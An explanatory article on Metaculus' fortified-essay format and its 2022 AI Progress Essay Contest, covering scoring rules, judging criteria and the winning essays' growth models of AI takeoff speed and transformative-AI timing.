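# Forecast Essays and Fortified Essay Contests about AI on Metaculus

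## What is a fortified essay, and why add an essay to a forecast?

A fortified essay is an argumentative essay that includes quantified forecasts and builds its case on forecasting questions. The name comes from Metaculus, a public website where people assign probabilities to precisely worded questions about the future. Metaculus introduced the format in November 2021 and used it in 2022 for a $6,500 essay contest on the future of AI. The Metaculus Journal, the site's outlet for long articles, publishes essays of the same kind.

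### How a Metaculus question works

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin were among the founders of Metaculus in 2015. Anyone can register and forecast. Every question comes with resolution criteria, which are written in advance and define which events will count as which answer. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, "When will the United States collapse?" is a poor question because people could argue forever about what counts as collapse. A question about the country's score in the Freedom in the World Report for 2050 is a good one. Forecasters use the term operationalisation for turning a vague question into a checkable one.

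That step matters a great deal for AI, because the milestone most people want a date for, artificial general intelligence (AGI), has no agreed definition. Loosely, it means an AI system that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Metaculus has two main questions on its arrival. The user Anthony (2020) opened the low-bar one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* It requires a single system to meet several tests, including a set type of Turing test, in which the system has to pass for a person in conversation, and a score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The high-bar question has stricter criteria. In late October 2025 the median forecast was October 2027 for the low bar and June 2033 for the high bar, so the statement "Metaculus expects AGI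 in 2027" was correct for the first question but nearly six years too early for the second.

Forecasters enter a single probability on a yes-or-no question and spread probability over the possible values on a question about a date or quantity. They can revise their forecasts until the question closes. Metaculus combines the forecasts into the community prediction, the number that most outsiders quote. It keeps only each person's latest forecast, orders these from oldest to newest, gives the *n*-th a weight proportional to e^√n, and takes the weighted median. Using the median limits the effect of a few extreme forecasts, and the weights favour recent ones. With *N* forecasters, roughly √N of them have to enter or change a forecast before the displayed number moves much. The low-bar AGI question had about 1,700 forecasters in October 2025, so about 41 people could shift it.

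Once the answer is known, Metaculus resolves the question, which means that it officially settles the outcome. Some questions end as "Ambiguous", because nobody can establish what happened, or "Annulled", because the criteria failed to provide for what did happen. Otherwise the forecasters get their scores. For a yes-or-no question the basic measure, the Baseline score, comes to

100 × (1 + log₂ *p*),

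where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% earns nothing either way. Near-certainty in the right answer earns almost 100, and near-certainty in the wrong one can cost almost 900. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* includes a worked case of why exaggeration does not pay. Someone who believes that an event has an 80% chance, and enters 80%, will score +68 or −132, for an expected score of +28. Entering 90% raises the prize to +85 but the penalty to −232, and the expected score falls to +21. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper": forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. A second measure, the Peer score, compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question. Metaculus averages both over the life of the question, so being right early earns more than being right late.

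Metaculus forecasters don't stake money, unlike participants in prediction markets such as Polymarket, who buy and sell shares in outcomes. Most put their public track record at risk instead. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists their motives as leaderboards, medals, tournaments with cash prizes, and the wish to be right.

### Why the number was not enough

Metaculus' scoring doesn't take a forecaster's reasoning into account. A forecaster who enters 70% after a week of reading gets the same Baseline score as one who enters 70% on a hunch at the same moment, and neither has to explain why. According to its *AI Progress Essay Contest* FAQ, Metaculus solicits essays because probabilities on their own are "sometimes silent on the underlying mechanisms" that push them up and down, and on what anyone should do about them. Forecasters sometimes explain themselves in the comments under a question,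 but Metaculus observed that this was "not directly incentivized". In a fortified essay, the writer can set out the reasoning behind a forecast, discuss what drives the outcome, explore the implications and recommend a course of action.

The remark about incentives was a little too strong even then. In January 2020 Metaculus had started the Bentham Prize, which paid $100 to $300 at a time for the most valuable user contributions. The site has since added yearly medals for comments and a weekly award, so a good explanation can now earn recognition without being an essay. The weekly ranking is based 40% on upvotes, 40% on votes from readers who report that a comment changed their mind, and 20% on votes on the "key factors" that a commenter has picked out.

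Forecasts were also meant to improve the essays. The format's first contest, Metaculus' *Szilard Fortified Essay Contest* (2021), offered $1,000 for essays on nuclear risk. Metaculus' *Szilard Contest FAQ* says that ordinary writing on the subject often leaves its predictions "too underspecified to act on or to falsify". For example, no outcome could disprove an author's claim that escalation is "a real possibility". If the author instead links a question and gives 4%, readers can check the author's calibration over many such forecasts by seeing whether events given 4% happen about 4% of the time.

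It is less clear how well essays fill the first gap. In 2024, about three years after the format began, Chevalier, a member of Metaculus' staff, still listed this gap among the site's unsolved problems: "Newcomers do not know what to do with a 75% forecast." Chevalier compared a bare forecast to a scientific article that gives results but no methods, sources or limitations, and said the existing solution was to tell people to read thirty very long comments. Chevalier's term for what is missing is reasoning transparency, which means writing that lets a reader see which evidence and assumptions support a conclusion, how strongly they support it, and what would change it.

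A lack of explanation may not be the main obstacle to forecasts influencing decisions, either. In *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting*, a forecaster who had been active on Metaculus since March 2020 knew of few cases in which a crowd forecast had influenced an important decision. The post names three conditions for such influence: the questions must bear on the decision, the forecasts must be accurate and trustworthy enough, and decision-makers must be willing to use them. Metaculus does cite one success, a partnership with the Virginia Department of Health in which forecasts helped set the level of COVID-19 genomic sequencing across the state. An essay can plausibly help with trust and willingness, but it does little to make a question relevant to a decision.

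### The parts of a fortified essay

The core of a fortified essay is a chain of five steps, which the writer may repeat several times. The example here is invented.

1. The writer makes a claim in prose: public bodies will soon stop paying people to check machine translations.
2. The writer links a question that stands in for the claim: "Will the European Commission report, before 1 January 2030, that in some calendar year it released at least half of its translated pages without human revision?"
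3. The writer gives the community prediction and its date: 40% on 1 March 2027. The displayed number goes on moving after publication, and without the date a reader in 2029 could not tell what the writer was responding to.
4. The writer states a forecast of 70% and argues for it.
5. The writer draws an inference: if 70% is about right, universities should stop expanding their translation degrees now.

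The writer has to make most of the argument at the fourth step. A probability of 40% means odds of 2 to 3 in favour, and 70% means odds of 7 to 3, which are 3.5 times higher. A writer who starts from the crowd's 40% and argues for 70% therefore needs evidence that is 3.5 times as likely to appear if the answer is Yes as if it is No. The crowd must also have missed or misjudged this evidence. The essay can't rely on the fact that machine translation is very good, since every forecaster on the question knows it.

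The writer can argue from the outside view or the inside view. Taking the outside view means forecasting from the record of similar past cases, such as how often large public bodies have dropped a human check within three years of its becoming technically unnecessary. That frequency is called a base rate. Taking the inside view means forecasting from the details of the case at hand, here the Commission's budget, its staff rules and the error rate of its software. The two views often lead to different forecasts, and the outside view takes more judgment than it seems to. Metaculus notes, in its introduction to an article by the forecaster Ryan Beck, that "base rate" can mean several things and that it is sometimes unclear when a forecaster may depart from one.

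If the question resolves Yes, the writer's 70% scores +49 and the crowd's 40% scores −32, ignoring the averaging over time. If it resolves No, the writer scores −74 and the crowd +26. The writer has to enter the forecast on the question itself, because a number that appears only in the essay earns no score. One result would be weak evidence of who forecasts better, and it takes many questions to tell skill from luck. A Yes is only 1.75 times as likely under the writer's forecast as under the crowd's, and a No is twice as likely under the crowd's forecast as under the writer's.

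The weakest part of the example is the link between the claim and the question. The Commission might keep a nominal human sign-off that takes four seconds a page, and the question would then resolve No even though the claim was substantially true. Careful scoring can't fix this, but the format puts the claim and the criteria within one click of each other, so a reader can notice the mismatch and discount the conclusion.

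### The vocabulary of the AI essays

The 2022 contest was about transformative AI, which Metaculus defined on the contest page as roughly "AI that precipitates a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution". This definition is based on AI's effects on the world, whereas AGI is defined by what a system can do. A system could therefore pass every test in an AGI question while the economy stayed much the same, at least for some time.

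Takeoff is the period between AI of roughly human level and AI far beyond human ability. People call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. In *Hyperbolic takeoff*, an essay submitted to the 2022 contest, the forecaster Ege Erdil called the debate over its speed one of the more controversial subjects in AI safety. A slow takeoff would give institutions some years to react, while a fast one might give them only months or less.

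Nobody can measure "far beyond human ability" directly, so forecasters often use gross world product (GWP), the world's total economic output in a year. At 3% annual growth, GWP doubles in about 23 years. Doubling within four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling within one year takes 100%. A common way to define takeoff speed is to ask whether GWP will complete a doubling within four years before it first doubles within a single year. If it does, the takeoff counts as slow, because the world will have seen an extraordinary boom before the one-year doubling. This measure can be checked, but it depends on AI affecting economic statistics, so a very capable system that its owners kept off the market would not register.

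### Citing the crowd, disputing it, forecasting against it

Writers use forecasts in these essays for three different purposes, and a reader needs to know which one applies before judging the argument.

A writer may cite the community prediction as evidence, and the general case for doing so is decent. Metaculus reports that events to which its community gives a 70% chance happen roughly 70% of the time, and that the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. (The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome; zero is perfect, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.) But such figures can come only from resolved questions, and the large questions about transformative AI had not resolved when the contest essays were written. Averaging also cancels individual errors only if they point in different directions, a condition that Metaculus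 attaches to the wisdom of the crowd. If most of the people drawn to AI questions share an assumption, the median will reflect it. It is safer to cite the crowd's old forecasts as a record of what informed people expected at the time. Metaculus' *Results from the AI Progress Essay Contest* describes how the entrant AABoyles used them this way to find out which advances in AI had come as a surprise.

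A writer can dispute the crowd's forecasts without knowing the right answer, by showing that they conflict. Marius Hobbhahn, another of the winners, found that the community's forecasts on broad economic and scientific questions implied a slow takeoff, while those on questions directly about transformative AI implied a fast one. This makes it hard to quote "what Metaculus thinks", though individual forecasters may not have contradicted themselves, since different people answer different questions.

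Finally, a writer can make a forecast that relies mainly on their own model and little on the crowd. Erdil gave a 50% chance that GWP would double in one year before it ever doubled within four years. Of the three uses, this one in principle exposes the writer most, because the forecast is the writer's own and it is clear what would make it wrong. But it may take a long time to find out. For example, Metaculus has scheduled the low-bar AGI question to close on 1 January 2200 if nothing settles it sooner.

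## How did the AI Progress Essay Contest work, and what did it reward?

The AI Progress Essay Contest grew out of a forecasting tournament that Metaculus launched in December 2020. The tournament's main page, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), divides a $50,000 prize pool into five parts. Four of them, totaling $43,500, were for accurate forecasters. The fifth, the $6,500 Dreyfus Prize, was for written analyses of the long-term future of AI. It was named after Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher known for his writing on the prospects and limits of AI.

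### Near questions for scores, distant ones for essays

The forecasting prizes covered three rounds of about 30 questions each. Contestants predicted results on AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) and other indicators 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. The best forecasters in the three rounds shared $7,000, $9,000 and $7,500 respectively, and the best across all rounds shared another $20,000. First place overall won $7,500, more than the whole essay budget.

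Each round also had questions that would resolve only after Metaculus had paid the prizes. In Metaculus' notice to contestants, *Forecasting AI Progress*, the organisers said that answers to these questions would not affect scores or rankings. They also said that the questions "might be the most important to answer" and that the forecasts would feature in the Dreyfus essays. The essay prize was therefore part of the design from the beginning, as a way to use forecasts that the tournament could not score in time.

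Contestants had to answer the distant questions to qualify for any forecasting prize, but they had no financial reason to think hard about them. Metaculus did promise to keep tracking everyone's long-range performance, which gave contestants some reputation to protect. Still, essayists who cited these forecasts couldn't assume that the $43,500 had encouraged careful answers.

Even the funded questions drew fairly weak forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned the forecasts in 2019, and that 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Prieto measured Metaculus' own aggregate forecast with a log score, on which spreading probability evenly over the possible range scores zero. The average was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of this type on the site. About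 30% of the forecasts did no better than an even spread. Prieto suggested that the questions might have been harder than usual or attracted less or poorer engagement.

### The rules for entrants

Metaculus accepted essays from 8 February to 16 April 2022. Each one had to include at least three forecasts from a set list and differ substantially from anything the author had published. Metaculus suggested 700 to 2,000 words and set a limit of 3,000, with another 500 for the bibliography and footnotes. Entrants did not need a forecasting record. Metaculus stated in the tournament rules that they need not take part in any forecasting round and that it would award the prize "solely on the merits of the submitted analyses."

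Moderators checked each essay and then published it without the author's name. Metaculus encouraged entrants to read and respond to one another's essays. This favoured those who submitted late, because authors could not edit their essays after submitting them, and rivals had two months to borrow from or rebut an essay submitted in February.

Hiding the writers' names gave unknown writers the same chance with readers as well-known forecasters, but it also prevented readers from looking up a writer's record to check their calibration.

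### What counted as a good essay

Metaculus told the judges to give two thirds of the weight to quality and one third to relevance. In symbols, an essay's total was

⅔ × quality + ⅓ × relevance.

Suppose the judges marked quality and relevance out of 10. An essay with 9 for quality and 5 for relevance would get about 7.7, and so would one with 7 for quality and 9 for relevance. A very good essay that strayed from the theme could therefore score as well as a weaker one that stuck to it.

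Relevance meant addressing the medium- and long-term future of AI, especially the likelihood, timing and impacts of transformative AI, and drawing on the tournament's questions and predictions. For quality, Metaculus listed five things:

- originality, in the sense of advancing understanding "in a fresh way or with a new perspective";
- a synthesis of at least some of the tournament's predictions into a coherent view of the future;
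- a solid understanding of forecasting and of AI;
- clear and enjoyable writing;
- accessibility to educated readers without specialist knowledge.

Metaculus gave no weights within this list, so a judge could treat originality as nearly everything or as one of five criteria. Using the tournament's forecasts counted under both headings, which made it hard to win with an essay that mentioned three forecasts and then ignored them. The criteria did not include accuracy. The closest was a solid understanding of forecasting, which judges could assess only from the essay's argument.

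Because the criteria were so open, much depended on the judges. Metaculus promised a "distinguished panel", but the contest page showed three photographs without names. The image files are named "jack", "owain" and "tamay". "Owain" is probably Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, whom Metaculus lists on the tournament's advisory board. "Tamay" is probably the person who posted the contest results from Metaculus under that user name. Jack's identity is unclear, since the advisory board has no one by that name.

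### The Szilard contest as a model

Metaculus had tried most of these rules a few months earlier in the Szilard contest on nuclear risk, which had the same split between near and distant questions. Metaculus' *Nuclear Risk Tournament* offered $2,500 for accuracy on questions that would resolve by the end of January 2024. Szilard essayists had to draw on the long-range questions in the *Nuclear Risk Horizons Project* (2021), most of which would resolve by 2030, 2035 or 2050.

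| | Szilard contest | AI Progress contest |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes | $300, $250, $200, $150, $100 | $2,250, $1,750, $1,250, $750, $500 |
| Topic | One of five set prompts | Open, with seven suggestions |
| Length | 750 to 1,500 words | Up to 3,000 words |
| Forecasts to include | At least three | At least three |
| Entries per person | One per prompt, so up to five | One, under the tournament rules |
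| Judges | Peter Scoblic, Matt Korda, Michael Aird | Three people, shown only in photographs |

The first announcement, *Competition for Fortified Essays on nuclear risk* (2021), gave 6 December 2021 as the end date, less than three weeks after submissions opened. Metaculus later moved the end date to 1 February 2022. The AI contest was scheduled from the start to run for more than nine weeks.

The set prompts made the nuclear essays easier to compare. For example, one prompt asked for the most likely way in which a nuclear war with hundreds of detonations could come about by 2050, so judges could compare the answers directly. In the AI contest, the judges had to weigh a model of economic growth against a review of old forecasts, with no obvious common scale.

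A more important difference is that the Szilard judges had to look for relevant evidence and reasoning and for what Metaculus called "high reasoning transparency". The AI contest's list of criteria has no such item, and it adds originality, which the Szilard list lacks. Writers in the AI contest could still lay out their reasoning in full, but the judges weren't explicitly told to prefer essays whose assumptions a reader could trace.

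The change may be explained by who was expected to use the essays. Metaculus planned to give the best nuclear essays to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises policymakers and foundations and employed Aird, one of the judges. An organisation that has to act on an essay needs to know how far to trust each step of its reasoning. Metaculus promised to publish the AI essays and bring them readers, but named no organisation that would use them to make decisions.

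### Over twenty entries, four winning authors

Metaculus received more than 20 entries and announced five winning essays by four authors. Ege Erdil won twice, and AABoyles, steven0461 and Marius Hobbhahn won once each. Erdil's second prize is odd, because the tournament rules limited each participant to a single Dreyfus entry and the contest page carried those rules over. Metaculus must have dropped or waived the limit.

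The results post doesn't give ranks or prize amounts. Metaculus describes the essays in the order Erdil, AABoyles, steven0461, Hobbhahn, Erdil, then congratulates the winners in the order Erdil, Hobbhahn, AABoyles, steven0461. Hobbhahn's place differs between the two lists, so at most one of them can follow the order of the prizes, and possibly neither does. If Metaculus paid the sums it had advertised, Erdil's two essays earned between $1,250 and $4,000, or 19% to 62% of the prize money. The post summarises each essay's argument but doesn't explain why the judges preferred it to the others.

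The contest's twenty-odd entries were a respectable turnout. The Impactful Forecasting Prize, a separate contest for written analyses of forecasts, ran from 4 February to 11 March 2022 and competed for some of the same writers. According to *Impactful Forecasting Prize results and reflections* (2022), its organisers hoped for 100 submissions and got 13, from eight people. They suspected that they had publicised it too late and that forecasters were busy with the war in Ukraine. Both contests paid an average of roughly $310 per entry or a little less. That is poor pay for building and testing an original model, so the people who did so can't have entered mainly for the money.

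### Paying for insight instead of accuracy

Three judges awarded the essay prizes based on how the forecasts and arguments looked to them, long before anyone could know the outcomes. Essayists could therefore exaggerate without penalty, whereas contestants in the forecasting rounds could expect to lose points for it.

Metaculus asked for a fresh perspective, so a writer might push a forecast away from the crowd's to look original. But a writer who could guess the judges' opinions about AI might instead stay close to them. The winning essays show little sign of forced originality. Erdil argued in one of them that progress in AI did not yet justify expecting an economic acceleration within about 20 years, and steven0461 wrote about worlds in which transformative AI has not arrived by 2050.

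*Hyperbolic takeoff*, which Metaculus published as one of the winning essays, shows a milder effect. Erdil ended it with three forecasts, the first of which gave a 95% chance that AGI would have "a big impact on economic growth years before the singularity". (The singularity is the date at which output in Erdil's growth model becomes infinite.) Metaculus could not have scored this forecast because "big" and "years" are undefined. A contest that paid for accuracy would have forced Erdil to define them. The third was the 50% forecast on takeoff speed, which would earn a Baseline score of zero whatever happened. Readers may still learn a good deal from the model behind it, but only a judge can reward an essay for that.

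The accuracy prizes didn't perfectly encourage honest forecasts either. Metaculus paid only the top five in each ranking. Honest forecasts give the best expected score, but not necessarily the best chance of finishing in the top five. A forecaster who expected to finish fifteenth with honest forecasts could exaggerate on many questions and hope to get lucky, since neither fifteenth nor fortieth place won any money. Even so, the prizes depended on what happened, so a contestant who gambled could lose.

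Metaculus had little choice but to use judges for events decades away. For a question that resolves in 2050, an organiser would have to hold the money for 28 years, and at a discount rate of 5% a year, a first prize of $2,250 would be worth about $570 to the winner in 2022. The result would also be weak evidence of skill, because a single outcome can't distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one. And if the event were a global catastrophe, there might be no one alive to receive the prize. Under its general competition rules, Metaculus normally scores by algorithm and discloses when a particular contest uses a judging panel instead.

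Metaculus could still have required every entrant to register a personal forecast on each question the essay relied on. This would have created a dated record to score in later years without delaying any prizes. The actual rule required each essay to include three forecasts, but a writer could satisfy it by quoting the crowd's. When questions resolve soon enough, organisers can reward both accuracy and analysis directly. In a later student contest with Metaculus, the policy research organisation RAND gave separate prizes for accuracy across 21 questions and for comments that identified the factors behind an outcome.

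Judges also have to decide what counts as insight, and measuring it by how much an entry changes their own forecast can encourage one-sided writing. The organisers of the Impactful Forecasting Prize had planned to judge entries mainly this way, but while judging they realised that it would reward entrants for pushing the judge as far as possible in one direction. RyanBeck, who won the first prize of $1,500, pointed out that it also gave people who already agreed with the judges' forecasts little reason to enter. The organisers ended up giving about equal weight to the change in the forecast, the judge's increased confidence in it, and the entry's usefulness to later forecasters. RyanBeck's entry, on whether genetic engineering would substantially raise IQ by 2050, moved the judge's forecast only from 56% to 50% but made the judge much more confident in it.

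Open Philanthropy nevertheless made changing judges' minds the main criterion in a much larger AI contest, which closed in May 2023 and paid $225,000 for six essays. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* gave 67% of the weight to considerations that changed a judge's beliefs and 33% to clarifying concepts. One reader asked for a broader panel, arguing that Open Philanthropy had "quite strong and niche views" about the future of AI. The same concern applies to any small panel, including Metaculus's. But the Metaculus judges could reward an essay that didn't change their own forecasts, and AABoyles won with a review of which past advances had surprised the crowd.

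## What did the winning essays with their own models argue?

Three of the five winning essays rest on probabilities their authors worked out themselves. Ege Erdil wrote two of the three. *Hyperbolic takeoff* estimates how long the world economy would take to change beyond recognition once AGI exists, and *Phase transitions and AGI* estimates how long it will be until a change on that scale happens. The third is steven0461's essay on worlds without transformative AI by 2050.

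### Growth that speeds up with size

Over the last 10,000 years, the world economy has on average grown faster as it has become larger. Roodman (2020) stresses in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that this is not exponential growth, which has a fixed doubling time. The earliest doublings of world output probably took millennia, while the one that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

Erdil's basic equation describes growth of this kind:

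dx/dt = r·x^(1+B)

Here x is output, dx/dt is the speed at which output rises, r sets the pace, and B sets how strongly growth accelerates with size. Dividing both sides by x gives a growth rate of r·x^B. If B is zero, the growth rate is r at any size, which is ordinary exponential growth. If B is 0.5, every doubling of output raises the growth rate by 41%, so each doubling takes only about 71% as long as the one before. Because the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. The equation therefore sends output to infinity on a definite date, the singularity. Starting from output x(0), the wait is

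t = x(0)^(−B) / (B·r).

Roodman reads the projected infinity as a sign that output could rise enormously or that the system could collapse, not as a literal forecast. His reason is that growth that speeds up as output gets larger is unstable in both directions.

### Where B and r come from

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Erdil took B from Roodman (2020), which added random shocks to the equation and fitted it to GWP since 10,000 BCE. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55 (standard error 0.05), and the fitted model's median date for the explosion is 2047. Erdil rounded B to 0.5 and added a rough check. If the world economy grew by 0.1% a year around 1 CE, the equation puts the singularity 1,000/B years later. A B of 1 would have put it around the year 1000, so B must be lower. Erdil's own value gives a date of about 2001, which has also passed,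 but random shocks could easily account for a delay of a few decades.

Erdil argued that B could be carried over from human history to AI because it has no units. If human history had run a thousand times faster, r would be a thousand times larger but B would be the same. Erdil concluded that B might be similar for very different systems that improve themselves. B's lack of units means the value could carry over, but it isn't a reason to expect that it does.

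The pace r does have to come from AI. Before AGI, in Erdil's account, human effort and money limit AI progress, so the output of AI systems rises with f, the resources that people spend on improving them:

dx/dt = r·f^(1+B)

Erdil measured everything as a fraction of GWP, which was about $100 trillion. AI revenue was roughly $50 billion in 2021 and would be about $60 billion in 2022, an increase of 0.0001 of GWP in one year. Investment in 2021 was around $100 billion, or 0.001 of GWP. With B at 0.5, r is 0.0001 divided by 0.001^1.5, or about 3. Roodman's fit to human history, converted to the same units, gives an r of about 0.05. On these figures, AI improves itself about 60 times as fast as civilisation has.

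### Eight months, or two years

In Erdil's model, AI systems can do the work of improving AI once AGI arrives, so their output feeds back into their growth. Erdil first supposed that AGI arrived immediately and that the world devoted all of GWP to improving it, so that x(0) = 1. Output would then follow (1 − 1.5t)^(−2), with t in years. GWP would double in roughly 70 days and become infinite after 1/(0.5 × 3) years, or eight months.

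Erdil called the assumption behind this "fishy". A world that tried to spend everything on AI would drive up the price of chips, power and engineers, and would get far less for its money than the sum suggests. Erdil thought 10% to 20% of GWP was the most that could usefully go into AI. Putting those shares into the formula gives

- 10% of GWP: 0.1^(−0.5) / 1.5 ≈ 2.1 years
- 20% of GWP: 0.2^(−0.5) / 1.5 ≈ 1.5 years

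Erdil didn't publish these two results. The essay instead keeps the eight-month takeoff and moves AGI to between 2060 and 2080. By then GWP would have doubled two or three times, and 10% to 20% of it would be about as large as all of GWP in 2022. This is consistent, but it means the eight months apply to a takeoff in that later period. For AGI in the 2020s, the same model with the same spending limit points to a takeoff of one and a half to two years.

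The date matters because, in the formula, takeoff time is inversely proportional to the square root of the economy's starting size, so a world economy four times as large gets through takeoff in half the time. Erdil concluded that, other things equal, the later someone expects AGI, the faster they should expect takeoff to be.

### The assumption behind the three months

Metaculus led its summary of the essay with a takeoff of about three months. That figure comes from a simulation in which Erdil replaced the single values with probability distributions:

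| Quantity | Median | Range covering about two thirds of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| r | 3 | 1 to 9 |
| GWP when AGI is deployed, relative to today's | 90 | 7 to 1,100 |
| Share of GWP spent on improving AI | 6.7% | 2.2% to 20% |

The result depends mostly on the third row. Erdil gave the logarithm of GWP a mean of 4.5, which corresponds to a world economy about 90 times (e^4.5) as large as today's. Reaching that size would take about 150 years at 3% annual growth. Spending 6.7% of that economy's output on AI would make x(0) about 6, and the formula then gives 0.27 years, or a little over three months. In the full simulation, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were about one month, three months and one year.

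When Erdil substituted the Metaculus community's expectations for GWP at the arrival of AGI, the percentiles became four months, one year (the median) and three years. The three-month figure in the summary depends on Erdil's own expectation of a vastly richer world, which the summary doesn't mention. If AGI arrived at today's GWP, the formula would give about 2.6 years, using the median share of 6.7%.

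### A gradual handover from people to AI

All of these figures assume a sudden switch from a world without AGI to one with it. Erdil's last model replaces the switch with a gradual one:

dx/dt = r·(f + x)^(ρ(1+B)) · f^((1−ρ)(1+B))

The new quantity, ρ, measures how far AI can replace human effort in AI research. At ρ = 0 only human effort f matters, and at ρ = 1 AI substitutes for it fully. Runaway growth starts when the exponent on (f + x) passes 1, which happens at ρ = 1/(1+B), or two thirds when B is 0.5. So in this model, AI could set off runaway growth while people still did an essential part of the work.

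Erdil had no data on how ρ changes over time and so tried various paths. Most of the simulations showed a year or two of economic warning, with GWP growing by 30% to 70% in the year before the singularity. The usual test of a slow takeoff is whether GWP doubles in four years before it doubles in one, and the result varied from run to run. An eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling was more common, a difference that Erdil hadn't expected. In the final forecasts, Erdil accordingly gave a 75% chance to an eight-year doubling coming before a two-year one, and 50% to a four-year doubling coming before a one-year one.

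The other final forecast gives a 95% chance that AGI affects growth "years before the singularity". This is hard to reconcile with a median time from AGI to the singularity of between three months and a year. The forecast makes sense only if "AGI" there includes the partly capable systems in the gradual model.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, later estimated the length of the gradual phase, for which Erdil could only try out guesses. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports his prediction that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. AI far beyond human ability would follow within another year.

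### How much depends on B

The figures for AI revenue and investment do surprisingly little to produce a fast takeoff. Erdil measured AI progress when spending was 0.001 of GWP and applied the result to a world that spends a thousand times as much. The exponent 1 + B covers that distance. Because the estimate of r also depends on B, changing B and recalculating r from the same 2021 figures gives very different takeoffs, here with x(0) = 1:

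| B | r implied by the 2021 figures | Time from AGI to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | never; steady growth of about 10% a year |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 7 years |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 19 months |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 8 months |
| 0.6 | 6.3 | 3 months |

Without the exponent from human history, Erdil's data show an industry whose output doubles every seven years. Erdil's simulation also drew B and r independently. A high B should come with a high r, so the simulated percentiles understate the real uncertainty.

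The estimate of r also relies on little data. It uses one year's revenue growth, partly forecast, and an investment total that Erdil rounded from several sources with different definitions. The eight months would become nearly two years if the relevant investment was $200 billion, and less than three months if it was $50 billion. Revenue is also a loose measure of what AI systems can do, since a company can sell the same model to more customers without improving it.

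So is there any reason besides the historical fit to expect B to be above zero? Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, offered one from standard growth theory. In their model, output depends on technology and on capital raised to a power β. Better technology comes from research, with diminishing returns because new ideas get harder to find. If AI can do all the work, capital includes the workers, and an economy can then build more of everything it needs. Growth is hyperbolic, meaning that it follows an equation like Erdil's with B above zero, whenever

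λ/φ + β > 1,

where λ/φ measures how well research effort turns into technology. Erdil and Besiroglu took a value of 0.32 for λ/φ from a study of the US economy, so β needs to be above only 0.68. A β of 1 would mean that twice as many machines, including AI workers, produce twice as much.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that a small change in one assumption can overturn such results. In a model where output depends on capital alone, diminishing returns end the acceleration if the capital exponent is slightly below 1, but output goes to infinity if it is slightly above 1. The margin between 0.68 and 1 answers part of this objection, because research can make up for some diminishing returns to capital. But the margin exists only if AI can replace labour throughout the economy and inputs such as land and energy don't limit output. Even where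 the condition holds, it doesn't imply that B is anywhere near 0.5.

Growth could be very fast even if B were not above zero. Erdil and Besiroglu also considered an economy with fixed technology and no gain from size, in which people invest in AI workers as they would in machines. They estimated that the hardware for one such worker would cost about $15,000, assuming software as efficient as the human brain. At that price, an economy that invested 20% of its output would grow by more than 30% a year. There would be no singularity, but GWP would double in less than three years. The claim that AGI would greatly speed up growth is therefore more robust than any of the essay's figures in months.

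### How many doublings before the next phase?

Erdil's second essay starts from a different reading of history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides the past two million years into phases of steady exponential growth. World product doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting phase and about every 909 years in the farming phase, and it has doubled far faster in the industrial phase. It doubled 8.9 times during the hunting phase and 7.6 times during the farming phase (Erdil used 7.5). Hanson counted more than 9.2 doublings in the industrial phase by 2000, and world product has doubled again since then, so Erdil assumed 10 doublings so far.

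Erdil calls the move from one phase to the next a phase transition and defines transformative AI as AI that triggers one. The question is how many doublings the industrial phase has left.

Suppose that a phase has the same chance of ending in every doubling, but that nobody knows the rate λ at which endings occur. The length of a phase then follows an exponential distribution. Erdil started from the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for someone with no information about λ, which here is proportional to 1/λ. The two finished phases add two endings in 16.4 doublings. The industrial phase adds 10 more doublings without an ending, so the evidence amounts to two endings in 26.4 doublings. Averaging over all values of λ that fit this record gives

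P(at most d more doublings) = 1 − (26.4 / (26.4 + d))².

Erdil obtained the results by simulation, but for d = 2 the formula gives 13.6%, which matches the essay's 14%. The median is 26.4 × (√2 − 1), or about 11 more doublings, which would take about 220 years at Erdil's 20 years per doubling.

The essay also mentions a median of "around 7 doublings", which comes from a cruder estimate in which Erdil assumed a constant 10% chance per doubling. The full model gives a later date because it allows for the possibility that phases end much less often than that.

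If a transition comes within about a century, Erdil estimated a 65% chance that AI will cause it. AI research was the only part of the economy Erdil saw growing fast enough and plausibly able to spread that growth to the rest. The other 35% allows for a technology nobody has noticed, since an observer in 1400 would not have picked out industry. Even in that case, Erdil expected AGI soon afterwards, because an economy growing ten times as fast would quickly complete the necessary research.

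### The Bayes factor of 6

Erdil treated the 14% as a starting point, to be revised using what is known about AI. A 14% probability is odds of about 0.16, so raising it to 50% takes a Bayes factor of about 6, meaning evidence about six times as likely to appear if the phase ends within two doublings as if it lasts longer. Erdil judged that the evidence available in early 2022 came "nowhere close" to that.

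The factor of 6 in Erdil's essay applies to an acceleration within the next 40 years or so, because the calculation covers two doublings of about 20 years each. Metaculus' summary of the winners gives the period as about 20 years, but that is only one doubling, for which the formula gives 7% and the factor needed is about 13.

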